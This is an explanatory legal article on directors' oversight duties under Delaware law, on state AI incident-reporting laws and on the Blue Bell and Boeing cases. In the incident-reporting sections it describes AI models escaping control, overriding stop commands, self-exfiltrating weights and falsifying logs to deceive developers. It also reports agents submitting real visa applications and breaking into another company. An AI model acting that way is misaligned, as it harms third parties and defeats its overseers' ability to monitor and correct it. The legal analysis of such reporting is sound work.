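# Mandatory AI safety incident reports as red flags for company directors

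## What do directors owe when warnings of danger reach a company?

The directors of a US company owe it a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of serious risks, and they must act on what they learn from it. Suppose an AI company reports to the state that one of its models caused a serious incident, and the directors read the report but do nothing. Months later the model causes a worse incident, and the company loses a great deal of money. Can the shareholders sue the directors for the loss?

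Shareholders can sue the directors after a second incident, but they would probably lose unless they could show that the directors knew they had to act and chose not to. The severity of the second incident would matter much less than most people expect.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have made the question practical by requiring frontier developers, companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to state authorities within days. The developer writes the incident report itself. Delaware courts make most of the law on directors' oversight duties, but as of May 2026 none had decided an oversight claim about AI. Any answer therefore has to be drawn by analogy from their cases in other industries, such as health care, banking, ice cream and aircraft. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argued in CLS Blue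 Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI changes how directors prove their good faith but does not change the legal standard. Matera was writing mostly about companies that use AI to monitor themselves, but nothing in the cases points to a separate standard for companies that build AI.

### Boards, Delaware and suits on the company's behalf

A board of directors oversees the managers who run a company day to day. Allen (1996), the judge who gave the oversight duty its modern form, listed in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* the kinds of decision a board must make itself: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Officers and employees decide nearly everything else. Many directors have never worked for the company, so they rely mostly on what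 others tell them about an accident in a factory or laboratory.

US courts generally judge directors by the law of the state where the company is incorporated. Caremark was based in Illinois, the bank AmSouth in Alabama and the ice-cream maker Blue Bell in Texas, but all three were Delaware corporations. Many large companies choose Delaware for its long record of precedent and its Court of Chancery, a specialist court where judges decide cases without juries. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have recently tried to lure companies away by arguing that Delaware is too hard on directors.

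When directors fail in their duties, the company suffers the loss, so the claim against them belongs to the company. The board ordinarily decides whether the company sues, but it has a conflict of interest when its own directors would be the defendants. A derivative suit addresses this by letting a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. When Boeing's shareholders settled an earlier oversight suit, for instance, the $237.5 million went to Boeing.

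Under the Court of Chancery's Rule 23.1, however, a shareholder must either first demand that the board bring the claim or explain in specific detail why a demand would be futile. Shareholders in oversight cases usually skip the demand and argue that the directors could not fairly decide whether to sue themselves. The complaint must then contain facts showing that so many directors face a "substantial likelihood of liability", or are otherwise compromised, that no impartial majority remains. Naming every director as a defendant is not enough. The judge assesses each claim and each director separately.

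A rule about who controls a lawsuit therefore makes the judge assess the strength of the claim at the start, before any director has testified. The plaintiff needs specific facts when most of the evidence is still in the company's files. Shareholders often try to get some of it before suing through a books-and-records demand, a request under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to inspect company documents.

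### The two kinds of oversight failure

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors without cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage to ferret out wrongdoing". Chancellor William Allen read that case narrowly in 1996, when he was deciding whether to approve the settlement of a suit against the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after federal investigations into alleged kickbacks to doctors. He concluded that directors may assume their employees are honest, but must still try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system adequate to bring important matters to them in time.

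In Caremark, the case that gave the duty its name, Allen also saw almost no evidence that the directors had breached it. He thought the claims against them "extremely weak" and called the theory behind them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard ten years later, when Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, wrote for a unanimous bench in a case about a bank's failure to report suspicious transactions. Directors are liable for failed oversight in two situations:

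- they "utterly failed" to put in place any reporting or information system or controls; or
- they had such a system and consciously failed to monitor or oversee it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

In both situations the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Allen's opinion had still included the idea that directors "should have known" of violations, but under *Stone*, directors who did not know of them are liable only if they knowingly neglected their job of finding out.

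The red-flag claim belongs to the second situation. The wording literally describes directors who stop looking, but courts also apply it to directors who see a warning and ignore it. For that reason, *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, calls this half of the test the "Red Flags" prong. The directors in the opening example, who read the notice and did nothing, would face a red-flag claim. If the company's lawyers had sent the notice to the state without any director hearing of it, a shareholder would instead have to argue that the board had no working system for learning about such things. The two claims require different evidence, and the same incident could give rise to either.

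### Why carelessness is not enough

Both claims require bad faith, which here means conscious disregard of a known duty. Bad faith differs from negligence, and even from gross negligence, in kind as well as degree. Gross negligence does not meet this standard, even though in Delaware corporate law it is already "conduct akin to recklessness", as Zurn (2026) pointed out in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* when dismissing a suit over the panel that blew off a Boeing jet in 2024.

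Suppose a board receives an incident report, discusses it for an hour, and accepts management's assurance that a software fix has solved the problem. The fix fails. Perhaps any sensible engineer would have told the directors to ask for an outside test, but they did try to respond, and courts presume that directors choose their response to a warning loyally and in good faith. A second board reads the same report, understands that it has to do something, and drops the matter because an investigation would delay a product launch. Only the second board appears to have acted in bad faith. A shareholder may find it hard to tell the two boards apart, because all the shareholder sees is a report followed by another accident.

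Allen thought that this demanding test probably benefits shareholders as a class, because qualified people are more likely to serve on boards if a bad outcome alone cannot ruin them, while the remaining threat of liability still gives them a reason to do the job properly. He also made the moral argument that shareholders elect the directors, and if they wanted better judgment than these directors could honestly supply, they should have elected others. This reasoning is more persuasive for an investor than for someone injured by the company's product, but an oversight suit concerns what directors owe the company and is not meant to compensate the injured person.

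Company charters make bad faith even more important. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law allows a charter to include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care (carelessness). Companies adopt such clauses "almost universally", according to National Law Review's *An Expansion of 'Caremark'?* (2025). The clauses cannot excuse disloyalty or conduct that is not in good faith.

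Holland held that directors who knowingly neglect their responsibilities breach the duty of loyalty, even if they gain nothing by it. A proven oversight claim is therefore a loyalty claim, and the exculpation clause does not protect directors from damages for it. The clause also affects whether a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf without first demanding that the board do so. Where the charter has one, directors accused only of carelessness face no real prospect of paying damages. They can fairly consider whether the company should sue, so the court will not excuse the demand. A shareholder who wants damages from the directors has to allege bad faith or some other disloyalty from the start.

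### Red flags, yellow flags and mission-critical risk

A red flag is a warning that directors know about and that is serious and specific enough for ignoring it to suggest bad faith. Zurn, drawing on earlier decisions, required "a need to act so clear" that inaction implies conscious disregard. The warning must also resemble what later went wrong. If a company's model helps someone make a weapon, for example, earlier reports of stolen customer data would not count as a warning of that harm, even if the board ignored them.

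Decisions differ on whether the warning has to concern lawbreaking. Zurn quoted one under which a red flag may show that the company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and another under which the ignored risks "must be legal violations". The second wording is narrower because directors have wide discretion over business risk but none to let the company break the law. Zurn also quoted a 2022 opinion in a cyberattack case, in which the judge observed that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failure to monitor business risk. The judge could imagine it happening only in "an extreme hypothetical".

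This is a serious problem for anyone suing over AI, because a model might do great damage without its developer breaking any law. Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics suggests that some of AI's risks are extreme enough that it could plausibly supply the extreme hypothetical. No ruling supports that suggestion yet, and a shareholder would have a much stronger case with a warning that the developer was violating a statute.

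Yellow flags are weaker signs, and courts have no comparable test for them. The phrase appears in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's decision on a fatal listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, where managers had received reports containing "red, or at least yellow, flags" that never reached the board. For an AI developer, a quarterly slide that lists "misuse of our models" among the company's main risks would be a yellow flag at most. A good candidate for a red flag would be a memo telling directors that a particular model has twice escaped its test environment by the same route, that the repair failed, and that this breaches a legal requirement.

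Courts should not treat every yellow flag as a step towards liability. Updates on general risks may only show that the reporting system works, and punishing directors for receiving them would give boards a reason to ask for fewer. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." But directors cannot ignore the weaker signs. Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight* advises boards to classify recurring bad news and connect one item with the next. This is sensible because several vague reports can together amount to a specific warning.

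How much a board must do to hear of warnings depends partly on the risk. A mission-critical risk is one so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. Strine used the phrase for food safety at Blue Bell, a company that made little besides ice cream. Its directors pointed out that regulators inspected the plants and that managers received the results. Strine rejected this argument because compliance by managers did not show that the board had any system of its own for monitoring food safety.

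The courts have given no clear test for what else counts as mission-critical. Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics reviewed the cases and found that the label attached most readily to legal compliance in a company's core business, and sometimes to one key operation of a company with several. It might also extend to a danger that no binding law covers, such as a cyberattack on an online service provider. A developer that sells only access to its models looks much like the ice-cream maker. The argument is harder to make for a conglomerate with an AI division. Even if the label applied, plaintiffs would still have to prove bad faith in both cases, and Zurn repeated an earlier court's remark that even for mission-critical operations "*Caremark* does not demand omniscience".

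### How often shareholders succeed

Most oversight suits end at the motion to dismiss. Strine explained that plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that the board had some oversight system, such as a committee responsible for the risk, a schedule of reports or an outside auditor. They then have to show that the board consciously decided to ignore a red flag, and company documents rarely record such a decision.

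Several oversight claims against directors survived in the two years after *Marchand*, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), but since 2023 the Court of Chancery has dismissed claims against the directors of several companies and let some others proceed. In February 2026, Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reported a ruling that directors and officers who failed to respond in good faith to clear red flags of sexual misconduct could face such a claim. The court dismissed the Boeing claims in August. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, concluded from that decision that Delaware judges examine in detail what the board did and do not assume that directors erred because a disaster made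 headlines.

Trials are even rarer. Shareholders of Meta, which also develops large AI models, took an $8 billion claim to trial in July 2025. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that this was perhaps the first oversight trial involving a public company's director. *Marchand* reached trial only in February 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. When the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable", even though the court had reacted skeptically to their testimony about how Blue Bell had monitored red flags.

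## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

To use an incident report as a red flag, a shareholder first needs an incident that the developer had to report, and most AI failures do not qualify. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical words, which come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Three of the four kinds of event in the definition require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer, which the developer may have to report even if no one has been hurt, but only if the event meets several conditions at once.

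As of December 2026 only California's law is in force. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Who has to report

All three laws require frontier developers to report incidents. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and a company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training such a model. An accident can qualify even if the developer has only used the model internally.

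A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers face fines for failing to report, but a smaller one that did not report a critical safety incident would still be breaking the law. Directors who knew about the failure to report therefore could not defend it as a business decision.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies have the duty to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies may have qualified without the public knowing, because the transparency reports that SB 53 requires for new models do not have to state how much computing power was used in training. Starting in 2027, New York and Illinois will require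 large developers to file disclosure statements and will publish lists of those that have filed.

### Incidents that require harm

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer must report an incident when someone accesses, alters or copies out the weights without permission and death or bodily injury results. For example, if an intruder alters the weights of a model that hospitals use to calculate drug doses, and a patient receives an overdose as a result, the developer must report it. The theft and sale of its best model's weights to a competitor could badly damage the company, but it is not a critical safety incident if nobody is injured.

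The legislature probably left out property damage on purpose, since it included such damage when it defined the same kind of incident in SB 53's whistleblower protections. That wider definition only helps determine which employees are protected and does not expand the duty to report.

Loss of control over a model must be reported if it causes death or even one bodily injury. For example, a model that directs warehouse robots might keep overriding the operator's stop command until a robot breaks a worker's arm, which would count as loss of control on almost any reading. If the model instead misjudged the height of a shelf and dropped a box on the worker, the developer could argue that the model was under control and made a mistake. That argument might succeed because the legislature did not define "loss of control".

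Even a clear loss of control falls outside this category if nobody is physically injured. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August 2026 it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic told the government, but nobody had been hurt. Nobody was hurt in July either, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. California officials said that this incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

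The last of the harm categories is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

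- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or
- evading the control of its developer or user.

If a model acting on its own attacked a power company's network and destroyed $1.2 billion of equipment, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was injured. If the damage came to $400 million, the developer probably would not have to. A $5 billion fall in the power company's market value would not count, because all three laws exclude lost equity value from property damage.

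The definition produces some odd results. If a criminal directed the model at every step of the $1.2 billion attack, the developer could argue that the attack did not count because the model had human supervision. The text does not specify whose supervision matters. The definition also excludes cases where a model repeats weapon instructions from a public textbook, however many people die, if the same information was available in a substantially similar form without AI.

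The $400 million case is less certain than it looks, because a lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk "materializes" as soon as the dangerous conduct does any harm. An attempted mass poisoning that killed three people would then count. The more natural reading is that the risk materializes only once more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured. A cautious developer would probably report the poisoning anyway.

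### Deception before anyone is hurt

A model's deception of its developer is reportable without any injury or damage, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The model uses deceptive techniques.
- It uses them against its own developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- The deception happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
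- The manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

For example, a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, might copy its own weights to an outside server during a routine task inside the company and edit the activity logs so that nobody notices. If investigators then found that the copy could have attacked hospitals and power grids without human help, the event would meet every condition, even though the copy never attacked anything.

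Small changes to the facts would put this incident outside the definition. If the agent had lied to a customer instead, it would not have deceived its developer. If it had switched off the logging and left a note explaining why, it would have subverted a control without deception. If it had edited the logs only to hide a failed software test, it would have deceived its developer and undermined the monitoring, but few people would think this increased the risk of mass death.

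Engineers who test whether a model will falsify its logs do not have to report it if the model does so, because the exception for evaluations covers deception that a test was designed to elicit. The exception arguably does not apply if they are testing how well the model can break into computers and it unexpectedly falsifies the logs to hide what it did.

The condition about increased risk leaves the most room for judgment. The legislature set no baseline for measuring the increase, and the developer makes the first assessment. If the developer concludes that the deception did not increase the risk, it files no report, and state officials may never learn of the event.

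Reports of deception are nevertheless the most useful category for shareholders, because they could warn directors before the first disaster. Reports of injuries or catastrophes concern harm that has already happened, so they can serve as red flags only for similar events later.

### California: 15 days from discovery

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Developers can report confidentially through a portal linked from the web page of OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and members of the public can use the portal too. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

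If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has just 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This rule covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. If a model has escaped from a test and might soon injure someone, the rule applies only if the escape also fits one of the four categories, most likely deception.

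An incident report needs only four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description; and
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The developer does not have to explain the cause, describe a repair or state whether its directors know. It may amend the report if it learns more, but SB 53 does not expressly require it to. The report could therefore be one of the least detailed documents the company has about the incident. However short the report, the developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although SB 53 exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

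A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and shareholders are unlikely to sue directors over a loss of that size. A large derivative claim would more plausibly concern the company's losses from the incident itself or from a later one.

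The same penalty applies when a large developer breaks its frontier AI framework, the document it publishes to explain how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the company can promise more than the law requires. If it promised to investigate every escape from a test environment within a week and then ignored one, it could be violating SB 53 even though the escape was not reportable. A director who knew about the broken promise would have a warning of illegality even without an incident report.

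### New York: 72 hours, with two starting points

Many summaries of New York's RAISE Act are out of date because they predate its amendment. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she had already agreed with the legislature to change it, and she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amending bill, S8828, on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

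The amending bill replaced the whole article on frontier models. The earlier version gave large developers 72 hours after learning of a safety incident to report it to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

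The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to send the reports to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The deadline is still 72 hours, counted either from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred or from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

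The drafters joined the two starting points with "or" and did not say which one controls when they fall on different days. It is safer to count from the earlier date. If a developer could always wait for its own formal determination, the reasonable-belief test would have little effect, and a company could postpone the deadline by postponing the meeting at which it decides. The office could use its rulemaking power to settle the question.

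The reporting deadline can depend on whose knowledge starts the clock. In a hypothetical case, engineers notice gaps in an agent's activity logs on March 1, 2027. By March 4 they have enough facts to reasonably believe that the agent deceived them in a way that meets every condition. The company's safety committee formally reaches that conclusion on March 12. In New York, the report is due on March 7 if the engineers' knowledge starts the clock, and on March 15 if the committee's determination does. In California, it is due on March 19 if the company "discovered" the incident when the engineers understood it, and on March 27 if the company discovered it when the committee decided.

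New York requires the same four items in a report as California and has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The office may consider requiring further information after an incident, so New York could eventually obtain a fuller account than California does. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, which will include almost any model sold nationwide. It does not apply to academic research at the state's accredited universities.

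### Illinois and the three laws compared

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act uses the same four categories, but its 72 hours have only one starting point, when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. In the invented timeline, the Illinois report would be due on March 7.

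The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The largest difference is that Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require these audits.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
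|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028) |
| Report goes to | OES | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts with | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
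| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

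From January 2027, a developer whose model is available nationwide will in practice have three days to report, because the same event will usually trigger all three laws. California's longer deadline will matter mainly for late additions and for the occasional model that is unavailable in the other two states.

Shareholders cannot sue under any of these laws. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. But all three legislatures provided that the new duties add to those under other laws. Even if a developer meets its duty to the state by reporting on time, its directors still owe the company whatever oversight Delaware law requires.

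### Reporting under a federal rule instead

Each state offers developers a way to avoid reporting the same event under several different rules. In California, OES can designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's reporting rules. Its incident reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to provide for reports to California. A developer that declares to OES that it will follow the federal standard complies with the state's reporting rules for as long as it follows that standard.

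A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53. If OES designated a federal guidance document and a developer chose to rely on it, California could enforce the guidance, even though it is normally voluntary and the federal government could not enforce it. Directors would then have to treat a missed federal deadline as a breach of state law.

New York's version is similar, but a developer that uses it must send the state office a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original. New York therefore still receives every report, while California might not. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. If a federal rule doesn't require audits, it could satisfy California and New York, but the developer would still have to report to Illinois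 within 72 hours.

The federal government has begun to produce candidates for states to designate. Hoefer recounts that in October 2026 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defense official in charge of designing a process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents and responding to them. A state probably could not designate a public demand for disclosure. It might be able to designate the voluntary practices, but only if its officials found the reporting standards in them at least equivalent to the state's own.

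Congress could also override all the state duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of 2026, that would create a federal duty to report critical safety incidents and restrict state laws on AI model development for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

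### Proposals to widen the definition

California may soon require more reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, concluded that the state will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, on November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

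These are proposals, and the four categories stay as they are until the legislature changes them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. That review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

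## What part did ignored warnings play in Marchand and Boeing?

A shareholder who wants a court to treat an incident report as a red flag will rely mainly on *Marchand v. Barnhill* and on the suit that followed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In *Marchand*, Blue Bell's directors apparently never received the warnings about listeria, and they were sued for having no system for receiving such warnings. The warning that Boeing's directors ignored was the first crash, and the regulator let the plane keep flying until after the second. Short accounts often wrongly describe both as cases in which a board ignored a regulator's warnings until people died.

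### Blue Bell's warnings stopped with its managers

Between 2009 and 2013, inspectors found disrepair at Blue Bell's plants and raised concerns about health risks. The company then began to find listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal food poisoning. The facts before Strine included five positive tests in 2013, a positive result from an outside laboratory in January 2014, and ten positive tests during 2014. In 2015, one product also exceeded the legal limit for coliforms, bacteria that can indicate poor hygiene.

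Blue Bell began a limited recall in February 2015. Regulators then found listeria at all three of its plants, and investigators traced several illnesses, three of them fatal, to its ice cream. The company recalled all its products, stopped all production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It ran so short of cash that it had to take an emergency private equity investment.

The early warnings went to management. LexPlug's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* names management's leaders in those years as Paul Kruse, the chief executive, and Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, inspected the company's books and records to find out what the board had heard. Strine recounted that the board minutes for the year before the outbreak did not mention the listeria reports. The board first discussed the problem two days after the February recall, when contaminated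 ice cream had already left the plants.

At the start of a case, the judge has to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favor. A board that had heard about repeated findings of listeria in an ice-cream factory would probably have mentioned them somewhere in a year of minutes. If the minutes don't mention them, it is reasonable to infer that nobody told the directors. That inference falls short of proof, because someone may have mentioned the tests over lunch or in a meeting whose minutes were brief.

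At least two directors, Kruse and Bridges, may have known about the tests. Both are defendants, and Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, who now has the case, wrote in December 2025 that all the defendants were directors at the time of the events. Any knowledge the two had did not make the other directors aware of anything.

### The claim against Blue Bell's directors

Marchand made separate claims against the executives and the board. According to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), the executives were accused of disregarding the contamination risk, and the board of having no system to oversee food safety. The case therefore included an accusation of ignoring warnings from the beginning, but Marchand made it against the executives, who had received the warnings.

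The Court of Chancery dismissed the whole complaint in September 2018. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in June 2019 and let both claims continue. The claim against the executives survived because the court doubted that enough of the board could fairly decide whether to sue Kruse. The deciding relationship was between the Kruse family and one director, W.J. Rankin. Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* reports that Rankin owed a long career to the family and that there had been fundraising in his honor.

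Strine rejected the directors' defense even though Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and paid outsiders for testing and audits. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists the gaps that persuaded the court: Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, no process for raising food-safety concerns to the board, and no regular schedule for the board to discuss them.

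These gaps were much more serious because the company made food. Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019), in *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*, quote the court's description of food safety as the "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue" for such a company. A board may delegate a great deal to managers, but Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) concluded from the decision that a board may have failed in its oversight duty if it leaves compliance entirely to them.

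The listeria reports were evidence for the no-system claim. They showed that managers had important information for more than a year and that no company process brought it to the directors. Without any positive tests before 2015, Marchand could still have complained about the missing committee, but it would have been much harder to argue that a committee would have made a difference, because it would have had no alarming results to review.

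### From the first 737 MAX crash to the second

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position on the wing, and its nose tended to rise too far in flight. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could make it repeatedly push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. In 2013, engineers proposed a safeguard against false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. The pilot manuals did not explain MCAS.

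Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, drew the following sequence from the shareholders' complaint and Boeing's own documents.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. |
| November 5 | Chief executive Dennis Muilenburg first writes to the board about the crash. The half-page email calls the fleet safe and does not mention MCAS. |
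| November 12–13 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that Boeing withheld information about the new system. A director forwards a news summary to Muilenburg, who tells the board that the article is "categorically false" and blames the crew. |
| November 23 | The directors gather for the first time since the crash, on an optional conference call. No minutes exist. |
| December 16–17 | At a regular two-day meeting, the board allots five minutes to a legal memo that covers the crash among other matters. |
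| February 24–25, 2019 | The board decides to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators finish theirs, or until it considers one appropriate. |
| March 10 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes shortly after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. |
| March 13 | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounds the 737 MAX. The directors then hold a call about whether Boeing should ground it. |

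Zurn concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board turned a blind eye to a red flag, although some of the board's conduct could pass for oversight. The directors received several updates, and in its notes for the November call, management explained MCAS and described a software change that would limit the system's response to bad sensor data. A director could reasonably say that crash investigations are technical, that the authorities were already conducting one, and that the company's engineers were working on a fix.

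On November 13, Muilenburg sent the whole board a memo responding to a report that Boeing had put a system into its planes without telling the pilots. The directors had therefore heard of a possible cause of the Lion Air crash that was present in every 737 MAX then carrying passengers. Muilenburg also offered them two other explanations, the Lion Air crew and, on the November call, a repair shop that might have serviced the sensor incorrectly. Waiting might have been defensible if the directors had known only that a plane had crashed, since a crash does not always reflect on the manufacturer.

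The directors' response is the main evidence that they neglected their duty knowingly. In December, according to the records, they focused mostly on supply problems and restoring profit. Kenneth Duberstein, who had until recently been the lead director, wrote to Muilenburg about the bad press and the effect on deliveries. No minutes or agendas from November 2018 to March 2019 mention any discussion of grounding the plane. At a February meeting that ended 13 days before the second crash, the directors considered an investigation and put it off, which is harder to excuse than never having thought of one.

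Later in 2019 David Calhoun, who had succeeded Duberstein as lead director, told newspapers that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Zurn found on the pleaded facts that both statements were false. They hurt the directors' case because a director who falsely claims that the board responded promptly presumably knows that it should have.

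After the second crash, the board also took steps that it had already known enough to take in November 2018, which made its earlier inactivity look like a choice. In April 2019 it spent about two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX, critically assessed MCAS for the first time and set up a committee on airplane policies. Arthur Collins, the director who had forwarded the news summary, reminded Calhoun that board meetings began with product quality and safety at another company where they had both been directors.

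### Why the no-system claim against Boeing also survived

Before the crashes, none of the Boeing board's five standing committees was responsible for airplane safety. The Audit Committee handled risk in general but never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of the plane's development until its grounding. When the board approved the plane in August 2011, no director asked whether the larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. John Briggs, who left the board that year, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

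Warnings inside Boeing stopped below the board, as they had at Blue Bell. Engineers' concerns went to an internal Safety Review Board, run by middle managers, that had no reporting line to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a longtime manager at the 737 factory wrote to the head of the program that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and admitted being hesitant about putting family on a Boeing airplane. Some such complaints reached senior management, but none reached the directors.

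The shareholders used these facts to claim that Boeing, like Blue Bell, had no board-level system for safety. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) divides the ruling by date, placing the missing system before the first crash and the ignored red flags after it. This simplification is useful, but the shareholders argued that the board still had no system between the crashes.

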